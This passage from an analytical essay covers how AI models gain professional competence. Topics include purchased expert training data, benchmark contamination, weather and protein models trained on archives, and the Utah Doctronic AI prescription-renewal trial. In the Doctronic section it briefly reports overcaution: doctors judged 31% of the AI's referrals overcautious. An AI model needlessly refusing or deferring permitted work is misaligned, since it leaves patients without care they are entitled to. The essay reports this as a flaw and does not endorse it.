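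Mercor's June results also suggest uneven transfer. On its software engineering test, Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5%, about 20 points more than Claude Opus 4.8. On the tasks for lawyers, bankers and consultants, it scored only 2.5 points more. An improvement in general ability should have raised the professional scores more, unless those tasks are much harder to improve on. The margin of error on each professional score is about four points, so the real gain could be larger.

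Developers probably know much more about transfer between domains than they have published. Huxiu reports that Chinese model makers now train models with and without a purchased dataset to see whether it was worth the money, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. The same training runs could show whether training on banking tasks also improves a model's legal work.

### Why rising scores don't settle the question

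AI systems have become much better at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

This increase could come from general ability, practice on purchased tasks, or both. Over the same period, developers trained larger models, bought more tasks, ran more reinforcement learning and improved the software around the models. Each of these would raise the score, and we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

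The people who write the tests also overlap with those who write the training tasks. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers more than a thousand tasks in 44 occupations, created with professionals who average 14 years of experience. Other experts compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which result to prefer, and by January 2026 they rated GPT-5.2's work as good as the professional's or better about 71% of the time. Kourabi and Patel note that contractors who write training tasks are the sort of experts who help build such tests. Mercor runs the APEX-Agents benchmark, which ranks models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and also sells training data to all three companies. Training on several thousand similar tasks could raise a model's score even if no test questions leaked.

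A developer could separate the effect of purchased expert data from other causes of improvement by comparing benchmark gains in occupations for which it bought data with gains in those for which it didn't. Suppose scores rose by 30 points in the occupations with purchased data and by 25 in the rest. Most of the improvement would then have come from something other than practice in that occupation. If scores in the occupations without purchased data had risen by only five points, the purchased data would be the better explanation. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the companies keep their training priorities secret.

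In Mercor's June results, Gemini 3.5 Flash beat Claude Fable 5 by nine points on banking tasks but trailed it by more than four on legal tasks. Differences in the expert data their developers bought could explain this reversal, but the evidence is weak. Each profession accounts for only part of the benchmark, so the reversal could also be due to chance.

### Work that nobody can rehearse a thousand times

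Patel argues that reinforcement learning requires both tasks with checkable answers and the ability to run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. Patel calls the second requirement "grindability" and thinks it explains why models learned to use ordinary websites more slowly than they learned to write code. A developer can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item, but Amazon would soon notice and block a thousand agents going through its checkout. Developers can avoid this by building a copy of the site, and Patel expects quick progress once models can build accurate copies themselves.

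Nobody can copy a jury or a market in the same way. The table applies Patel's two conditions to several kinds of professional work:

| Work | Can someone check the result? | Can a developer repeat it thousands of times? |
|---|---|---|
| Building a financial model in Excel | Yes, against a reference solution | Yes |
| Drafting a contract | Partly, with an expert's checklist | Yes |
| Managing a long-term illness | Yes, after months or years | No, each patient is treated only once from a given state |
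| Trading profitably | Yes | Only on old prices, which don't react to the model's trades |
| Winning a court case | Yes, often after years | No |
| Building a business | Yes, after years | No |

Physical experiments fall in between, because a laboratory can repeat them but must pay each time. According to Kourabi and Patel, one biological experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours. At $500 each, 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000, whereas 64 attempts at a coding task cost very little.

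Developers can break such work into parts that a model can rehearse. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* interprets OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes long reports from web sources, as an example of this approach. OpenAI trained it on tasks that involved browsing and running code, and the essay suggests that instructions and longer running times then let it combine these skills to produce a full report. A law firm's model could likewise practise finding precedents and questioning a simulated witness without conducting a trial.

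But someone still has to score the parts. If experienced litigators grade a closing argument, the model learns what litigators think will persuade a jury, which may differ from what actually persuades one. In Google's test of appointment preparation, doctors' ratings were a poor guide to patients' ratings. Expert judgement is a good substitute for measured outcomes when experts regularly learn how their decisions turned out, but less so when they seldom do.

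### Domain experience without deployment

An attorney who writes tasks for $400 an hour is selling judgement gained from years of real cases, so the developer gets some of that experience without deploying its model in a law firm. Purchased expert data therefore supports the second meaning of "skip", in which developers do without field data but still collect material from the domain. It counts against the strongest meaning, in which a general model needs nothing from the domain, because the companies with the best pretrained models are among the biggest buyers. But a purchase shows only that the buyer thought the data was worth the price, and the model might have done fairly well without it.

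Purchased data is a better substitute for deployment experience in teaching skills than in local calibration. A simulated copy of Salesforce can teach a model where the menus are, but not what a salesperson once promised Dovewood Analytics. Some of the data on sale also comes from deployment. One Chinese founder told Huxiu that a friend at DeepSeek had advised the founder's company to give up its app and sell its records of user behaviour instead. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can build training tasks from its own users' work. Both kinds of data come from deployment, but a buyer of the app's records would be relying on another company's product.

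In the third meaning, better pretrained models need less and less domain experience. Checking this requires knowing how many purchased tasks each model needs to reach a fixed standard, which the companies don't publish. If one model needs 5,000 purchased tasks to reach a given standard in accounting, and the developer's next model needs only 500, general training has replaced most of the purchased tasks.

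## Weather and proteins: learning from archives instead of the field

AI companies buy expertise one task at a time because few professions keep a complete, usable record of their cases and how each turned out. Meteorologists and structural biologists have kept such records for decades. Models trained on these records matched or beat the best existing methods before anyone had relied on the models for a real forecast or experiment.

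### A weather record without gaps

AI weather models learn mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Raw measurements would be hard to learn from, because weather stations are unevenly scattered and satellites measure radiation instead of temperature or wind. ECMWF therefore combines the measurements with a physical model of the atmosphere, a process called reanalysis:

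1. The physical model makes a short forecast from the previous estimate of the weather.
2. Software compares the forecast with everything that instruments measured over the same twelve hours.
3. The software adjusts the estimate to fit both, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate. Suppose the forecast for a town is 10°C with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer with a typical error of 1°C reads 13°C. The weights are 1/2² and 1/1², which gives an estimate of 12.4°C.
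4. The new estimate, called an analysis, goes into the archive and becomes the starting point for the next short forecast.

The result is an hourly description of the whole atmosphere since 1940 on a grid with points about 31 km apart, according to Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *Global reanalysis* that the daily number of observations used rose from about 0.75 million in 1979 to 24 million by the end of 2018.

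ECMWF's physical model fills in the values that observations don't supply. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, uses about 236 million numbers to describe the atmosphere at one moment. In a six-hour window, ERA5 had one observation for every 1,250 or so of those numbers in 1979, and one for every 39 in 2018. A model trained on ERA5 therefore learns from ECMWF's equations as well as from measurements.

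### From the archive to a forecast

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained GraphCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on later years. The model predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. It then uses each prediction as input for the next, and forty steps produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Training began with single steps and worked up to twelve in a row, which taught the model to limit the build-up of its errors.

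A standard score for such forecasts is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES, ECMWF's best single physical forecast, on 90.3% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of a weather variable, an altitude and how far ahead the forecast is.

RMSE favours blurry forecasts. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres per second is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and the other town will be calm. A forecast that picks one town has an average squared error of 800. A forecast of 20 metres per second in both towns has an error of only 400, even though neither town will have winds of that speed. GraphCast was trained on squared error, and its forecasts do become blurry at longer range. To check whether this explained its lead, Lam and colleagues blurred both systems' forecasts by the amount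 that gave each its best score, and GraphCast still won on 88% of targets.

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), a later DeepMind model, produces a set of sharp forecasts instead of one average. It starts from random noise and refines it step by step into one possible state of the weather twelve hours later. Different noise gives a different possible future, so a forecaster can run the model fifty times and count how many runs bring a storm to a particular coast.

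To score a set of forecasts, meteorologists use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = average distance from forecasts to outcome − ½ · average distance between forecasts

The second average covers every pairing of forecasts, including each one with itself. If the temperature turns out to be 20°C, two forecasts of 18°C and 22°C score 2 − 1 = 1. Two forecasts of 22°C are just as far off but show no uncertainty, so they score 2 − 0 = 2. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble of fifty physics-based forecasts on 97.4% of 1,320 targets from 2019.

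### What the European centre uses now

ECMWF has since built its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The single-forecast version began public testing in October 2023 and became operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The ensemble version followed on 1 July 2025, running alongside the physical system (ECMWF, 2025). Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report improvements of up to 25% over the physical ensemble for conditions above the surface. The physical ensemble still gave better forecasts of wind speed ten metres above the ground.

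In slides for its users, ECMWF (2026) compares the overall gain to ten years of research and development on physical models. Version 2 of AIFS went live on 12 May 2026 and added forecasts of waves and snow cover.

Even with training on the archive, AIFS still needed some corrections after release. ECMWF issued a new version in August 2025 to fix a problem with its rain forecasts. Another problem appeared when ECMWF improved the analysis from which both systems start their forecasts. The new analysis was more accurate, but it made AIFS worse. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. Version 1 had learned from the old analysis, including its peculiarities.

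Hospital models have similar trouble with a new site's records, but this problem was much easier to fix. ECMWF already had about five and a half months of test data from the new system, and fine-tuning on them restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. A small loss remained in Arctic temperatures, probably because the test data covered little of the winter.

AIFS still depends on the physical model for that analysis. ECMWF is also developing a system that forecasts directly from observations. *From observations to forecasts* (ECMWF, 2026) describes starting to run it in real time in November.

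### Proteins and their evolutionary relatives

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding a protein's shape by experiment, such as by firing X-rays at a crystal of it, can take months or years. Since 1971 scientists have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), which held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind developed AlphaFold 2.

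AlphaFold 2 also used a much larger archive of amino acid sequences from many species. The archive doesn't include the proteins' shapes, but the sequences contain clues to them. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one in the folded protein. If a mutation reverses the first charge, the two repel each other and the protein may stop working, unless a second mutation reverses the other charge too. So when two positions keep changing together across species, they are probably close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart on the chain.

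AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure roughly as follows:

1. It searches the databases for sequences related to the new protein and lines them up, so that matching positions fall in the same column.
2. A neural network passes information back and forth between these sequences and a table with an entry for every pair of positions. The table comes to represent which positions are close together.
3. A second network turns the table into three-dimensional coordinates.
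4. The system feeds its result back in and refines it several times, then estimates how far each part of the prediction can be trusted.

During training, DeepMind compared the model's predicted shapes with those in the PDB. It also had the model predict shapes for about 350,000 sequences without known structures, then trained the model further on its more confident predictions.

The field already had a demanding test in CASP, a competition that began in 1994. Its organisers collect sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Teams predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. The main score, GDT, is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.)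 If those percentages are 70, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 89.5.

In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and a score of about 90 is comparable to an experimental result. Its median on the hardest group of proteins was 87, compared with a little under 60 for the best system in 2018. DeepMind's 2021 paper in *Nature* reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. It also reports that accuracy dropped substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, so the system still depended heavily on its archives.

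By 2026 the main difficulty had moved from predicting the shapes of single proteins to predicting how proteins bind to other molecules, especially the small molecules that make up most drugs. AlphaFold 3 and several similar models predict the structure of the protein and the attached molecule together, which researchers call co-folding.

### Why these archives were enough

Predicting a hurricane's path or a protein's shape doesn't change it, so the archive shows what would have happened without the model, which is what the model has to predict. Medical records often don't show this. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with some condition would die untreated, but doctors treat all of them and only 10 die. A model trained on these records will estimate a 10% risk of death. If a hospital then withholds treatment because the risk looks low, the death rate rises to 40%.

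Old cases are also useful only if the same causes still operate. The climate has warmed since 1979, but the same equations govern the air, and the forces that fold proteins have not changed. The trouble with AIFS came from a change in ECMWF's analysis, not in the atmosphere.

Both archives are also large and consistent. ECMWF processed forty years of measurements from different instruments with one version of its software, and the PDB's depositors follow common rules. Finally, forecasters and biologists had agreed on how to score a prediction long before the AI models arrived, so developers could run thousands of tests against the archive without asking an expert to judge each result, and nobody could easily dispute which model had performed best.

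Medicine and law meet these conditions only in part:

| Condition | Medical records | Legal files |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome doesn't depend on what anyone predicted or did | Often true when reading a scan, rarely when choosing a treatment | Rarely true, since results depend on the lawyers' choices and many cases settle |
| The underlying laws are stable | Biology is, but treatments and recording habits change | No, legislatures and courts change the rules |
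| Records are large and standardised | Large, but codes and habits differ between hospitals | Published opinions are, but client files are private and have no common format |
| People agree on the score | Yes for deaths or test results, less so for good care | Only partly, since experts disagree about what counts as good work |

Medicine most resembles weather and protein prediction in narrow prediction tasks, such as detecting eye disease in a photograph. Doctors and lawyers also have to choose what to do, and the archive doesn't record what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Weather services avoid much of this problem because they issue the forecast and leave the decision to evacuate to others.

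### Storms stronger than any in the archive

Even a good archive may not contain the worst case. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested the effect of such a gap by removing the strongest storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They deleted every moment from 1979 to 2015 when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed nearly all hurricanes and typhoons in Categories 3 to 5. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms.

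The researchers then had the models forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, in which pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. The control version and the version trained on all the data did fairly well, although both made the storms slightly too weak. The version trained without strong storms barely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals. All of its forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 had the storm weakening at first, when its winds actually increased by 140 kilometres an hour in a day.

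The problem did not show up in the average scores. The weakened model was about as good as the others at predicting ordinary weather and even the paths of the strong storms, which depend mostly on winds over a much larger area.

FourCastNet could apply some of what it had learned about storms to a new place, but not to a new level of intensity. When the researchers removed strong storms from the training data for only the North Atlantic or only the Western Pacific, the models could still forecast some very intense storms there because they had learned from the other ocean. They did not benefit in the same way from the many low-pressure storms outside the tropics, which get their energy from a different process.

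Results for real records are similar. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts for local records set in 2018 and 2020, including 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone (one heatwave can set records at many places and times). HRES was more accurate than GraphCast and the other AI models on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as though their forecasts were capped near that record. The AI models all produce single forecasts, so blurring may account for some of the error.

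Three later studies are more encouraging, though none repeats the test with the strongest storms removed:

- In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai nearly twice as much rain in twelve hours as the models' training data contained for the area. GraphCast and AIFS predicted most of it five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the training data and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones.
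- Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested newer models that produce many sharp forecasts. DeepMind's FGN predicted the location of about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 better than ECMWF's physical ensemble did. Its peak winds were still too weak.
- Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, added a database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones to the training data. Five days ahead, their model's average error in a storm's position was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. It also predicted wind strength better than a specialised American physical model, with an advantage worth a day or more of extra warning.

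The last result suggests that some of the weakness came from the archive. ERA5's grid is too coarse to capture a storm's strongest winds. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that when Storm Egon reached France in 2017, instruments recorded a gust of 40.6 metres per second, but ERA5's maximum was 32.7. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would still put that gust a fifth too low. The cyclone database is only about 10 megabytes, against 20 terabytes of general weather data. A small expert record of the right cases can therefore correct a fault in a huge one, though it can't supply storms that have never occurred.

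### Molecules in unfamiliar positions

Protein models have a similar weakness. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduces Runs N' Poses, a test built from 2,600 structures of proteins with small molecules attached. All of the structures became public after September 2021, when the training data for AlphaFold 3 and three similar models ended. For each structure, the researchers measured how closely the molecule's position and the surrounding protein pocket resembled anything in the training data.

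All four models became less accurate as the resemblance decreased, and the researchers concluded that the models had largely memorised positions. The models usually found the right pocket. AlphaFold 3 modelled the surrounding part of the protein well in 92% of cases but had difficulty placing the molecule inside it.

More data of the same kind did not solve the problem. Boltz-2, a newer model, trained on over 25,000 additional PDB entries, so more of the test cases resembled something in its training data, but it did no better on those that didn't. Adding physical rules also had a limited effect. In 23.4% of predictions, the models had put atoms of the molecule impossibly close to the protein. One version of an earlier model, Boltz-1, corrected most of these errors with such rules, but was no better at placing unfamiliar molecules. The models did better with molecules that appear in the PDB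 attached to many different proteins, which suggests that variety matters more than the number of entries.

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (October 2026) gives a more favourable result. It compared predictions with 489 experimental structures of molecules attached to Mac1, an enzyme from the virus that causes COVID-19. Three co-folding models put 90% to 92% of the molecules in the right part of the enzyme, compared with 80% for an older method that fits each molecule into a known structure. The study reports accurate positions even for molecules unlike those in the training data.

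The two results may be compatible. A chemically new molecule can bind in a pocket in much the same position as an old one, which would be a familiar case in Runs N' Poses. The Mac1 result also comes from a single, well-studied enzyme. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* likewise found that co-folding generally beats older methods but has trouble with new binding positions. A drug company can therefore rely on these models more when improving a known type of drug than when looking for one that works in a new way.

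### Who did the fieldwork

GraphCast and AlphaFold 2 are specialised models, and neither gained its ability from general text. GraphCast has 36.7 million weights, about 1/2,000 as many as Llama 3 70B, and was trained only on weather data. The success of these two models is strong evidence that developers can skip most field deployment, but not that a model can do without data from the domain, since both needed an enormous amount of it.

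People had collected those data in the field over several decades. ERA5 draws on about 96 billion observations from 1979 to 2019, according to an abstract by Hersbach, and people had to launch the balloons and satellites and maintain the instruments. ECMWF's forecasters had also spent years finding faults in the physical model that fills the gaps between observations. Each PDB entry began as a laboratory project. If an average structure cost $100,000, a rough but common estimate, replacing the 170,000 available to AlphaFold 2 would cost $17 billion.

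Governments and universities paid for most of this work for other reasons, and AI developers could use the results almost for free. A company doing the same for hospital discharge decisions would have to pay for the record-keeping itself. It would also need some hospitals to vary their decisions in controlled trials, because ordinary records show only what happened when patients went home on the day their doctor chose.

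## Earning trust in a new domain

ECMWF trained its AI forecasting model on decades of archived weather, then ran it in public for about sixteen months before making it operational. Most of the model's skill came from the archive. The public trial gave forecasters a record of how the model performed on new weather, which they could check for themselves.

Unlike knowledge, skill and local calibration, trust depends on other people's judgment. A regulator decides whether a system may operate, an insurer whether to cover its errors, a doctor whether to act on its advice and a patient whether to use it. Training can make a model trustworthy, but these people can't tell from its weights whether it is. They need evidence, preferably from someone other than the seller. Some of that evidence can come from outside real-world use.

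### Three ways to build a record

The cheapest tests use past cases, and an outside group can make them more convincing by keeping the answers secret, as the organisers of the protein-folding competition did. But these tests can't show how people will respond to the system or reveal facts that nobody recorded.

In silent running, the system receives live cases and stores its answers, but nobody acts on them. Penda used this to see which warnings its control group would have received. Silent running reveals faults in live data and allows a clean comparison with staff, because they haven't seen the system's answers. It doesn't show what would have happened if someone had followed the system's advice. A forecast doesn't change the weather, so ECMWF could learn nearly everything about accuracy by running its AI model beside the physical one. It still runs both, which gives forecasters a second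 forecast to consult every day.

In supervised use, a person checks each answer before it takes effect. This shows how the system fits into real work, but it misses errors the reviewer can't detect. Reviewers who see the answer first may also go along with it, as clinicians in the Kenyan safety study often did.

American courts in effect require lawyers to supervise AI permanently. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that the law supports its arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas also required lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person would check any AI-drafted text against print reporters or traditional legal databases. The federal appeals court for the region considered a similar rule but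 decided in 2024 that existing duties were enough.

These rules let a lawyer use a model with no track record, because the lawyer answers for the result. They also require the same checks on the model's citations even if it has been accurate before. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) is more flexible about other work. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to check every later summary.

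### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has gone further than most places in letting an AI system work towards less supervision. State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but a state office can waive such rules for a limited trial. It did so for Doctronic, whose prescription renewal service opened in January 2026. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025.

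A renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), and works like this:

1. The patient proves his or her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed medicines.
3. A chatbot asks whether the medicine is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
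4. The system approves another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, or passes the case to a doctor.

The system may renew about 190 medicines. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs.

Under the agreement, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The state seems to apply the first threshold more strictly, since Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had to complete 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes before leaving the first phase. This is sensible, because a good record with hay fever tablets is little evidence that the system will handle blood thinners well.

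Even so, these numbers can rule out only fairly common errors. If doctors recognise every serious error they review, the chance that they will see none at all is:

| Renewals reviewed | Serious errors in 1 of 100 | 1 of 1,000 | 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (one drug class, first phase) | 8% | 78% | 98% |
| 2,250 (nine classes, first phase) | almost 0% | 11% | 80% |
| 11,250 (nine classes, 1,250 each) | almost 0% | almost 0% | 32% |

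A perfect record over all 11,250 renewals would show only that serious errors probably occur in fewer than one renewal in 3,750. So far, the trial is also far smaller than that. Nonalgorithmic cites state data, published by the radio station KUER in October, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January to September.

### What the doctors' agreement shows

Doctronic's own doctors supplied the results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

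Doctronic also publicises a figure of 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that this counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first questioned, so the second opinion could raise the score but not lower it. A fairer test would also give the second doctor some renewals that the first approved.

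A more serious weakness is that the doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic cites a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found no evidence in public materials that the system can read a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, the chatbot and the reviewer may make the same mistake, which will be counted as agreement.

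In the data through September, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI about safety in 13 renewals. If those 13 are the 3% left over from Doctronic's 97% figure, doctors had reviewed only about 430 renewals. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events, but it might not hear of one, because a patient who became ill might see a different doctor. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data for the state.

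Much of the missing evidence could come from running the AI silently, without acting on its decisions. A hospital group with full medical records could run it on several thousand prescription renewals that its own doctors were handling, then use later blood tests to check whether the AI or the doctors had been right. Intermountain and University of Utah Health, which have signed on to the state's wider experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*), would be well placed to do this. Real use would still be needed to learn how accurately patients answer the chatbot, how often rare harms occur and what doctors miss when patients no longer come in. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, often finds after six months that a patient's history or situation has changed.

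### Professional objections and legal liability

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service had opened. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the service. The state refused the next day, on the grounds that doctors were still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). Better test results would not have answered the board's complaint that nobody had consulted it.

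The professionals' objections also led to better safeguards. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and asking everyone on certain blood thinners about signs of bleeding. It also proposed blood tests and doctors' visits for some other drugs. The state has since set up a working group with the medical board and asked for its help assessing about 40 new proposals.

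It is less clear who pays when a renewal harms someone. The agreement protects doctors from certain licensing penalties if their only role was being the named prescriber. It also preserves the patient's right to seek any legal remedy from Doctronic, but Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

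In May the state office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice waiver and stop applying the cap to renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists changes to the terms among the trial's improvements. But at the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described a cap and mandatory individual arbitration.

Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In the same article, Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not settled who is liable, mostly because nobody has yet brought the question to them. An insurer therefore has few past claims to guide it. If one renewal in 100,000 led to a $500,000 claim, the expected cost would be $5 per renewal, more than the patient pays. At one in a million, it would be 50 cents. A few thousand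 reviewed renewals can't show which rate is closer to the truth, so the first insurers have to guess or limit what they cover.

### Records from another task or an older model

Doctronic applied to Utah with a record from a different task. In a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, co-written by both of the company's founders, its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The 91% agreement in Utah measures something else, so the lower figure doesn't show that the AI got worse. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, whereas a prescription renewal depends on whether an old treatment still suits the patient. The urgent-care record was therefore a good reason to allow a supervised trial, but not to skip one.

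A record from an older model is more relevant, but it goes out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart, while Utah's trial was still in its first phase after seven months. If the trial restarted with each new model, no model would finish it, but if new models inherited the old record automatically, that record would soon be about a system nobody was using.

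Smaller changes matter too. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, now that doctors have found many of its referrals overcautious. That would help patients, but the 91% figure came from the more cautious version. In a commentary that TechTarget cites, Mello warns that companies may be able to change a system significantly after its adoption with less scrutiny than it first received.

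American rules for medical devices offer a compromise. Since December 2022 the law has let a manufacturer ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain future changes along with the device. The FDA's guidance calls this a predetermined change control plan, and it has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing and testing them, including the results that a new version must achieve;
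- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The manufacturer can then release a new version without applying again, as long as it stays within the plan and passes the tests. In effect, the old version's record counts for the new one, on conditions the FDA and the manufacturer agreed on in advance. This works well for retraining a scan reader on images from another make of scanner. It is harder to apply to a new general model, which may differ from the old one in ways nobody thought to list.

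These rules may not cover Doctronic. Its executives regard the service as medical practice, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

A developer can also carry over part of a model's record to a new version by running both versions on the same saved cases. If the new model gives the same answer as the old one on 1,940 of 2,000 cases that doctors have already reviewed, the doctors need to examine only the other 60. ECMWF can do this easily because the starting weather for an old forecast is fixed. In a renewal interview, the new model may ask questions that the saved conversation doesn't answer, so doctors would have to supervise some live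 cases again after a major change, though probably far fewer than the first time.

### The cost of waiting

Too much caution also harms patients, and the AI should be compared with how they get prescriptions renewed now. The state's memorandum points out that Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill, typically 30 days' supply, without the prescriber's approval, and that doctors covering for colleagues often approve queues of requests with little individual review. Requiring full medical records only for the AI's renewals would hold it to a stricter standard than these pharmacists and doctors.

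The memorandum also cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking medicine as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including being unable to afford it. According to the memorandum, the existing shortcuts are only a partial defence of the AI, because a pharmacist may know the patient and missing records matter most in long-term illness. It recommended encouraging patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, without requiring either.

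People can easily stay cautious after the evidence stops supporting it, because they notice a harmful renewal more readily than the harm from a renewal that never happened. Utah guarded against this somewhat by setting the thresholds in advance. The state has to justify keeping full review after the system has met them, and Doctronic has to justify any request for less review before then.

The public has adopted AI advice without waiting for such a record. Doctronic says its health chatbot had handled more than 14 million conversations by the time the company applied to Utah for a waiver to renew prescriptions. It didn't need a waiver to give people information. People without lawyers also use general chatbots to prepare court filings. Popularity is weak evidence of accuracy, since users often can't tell when an answer is wrong, as in the British chatbot study. But it does show that AI needs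 a track record to enter a field only where somebody can refuse the result, such as a pharmacist who needs a valid prescription or a judge who can reject a filing.
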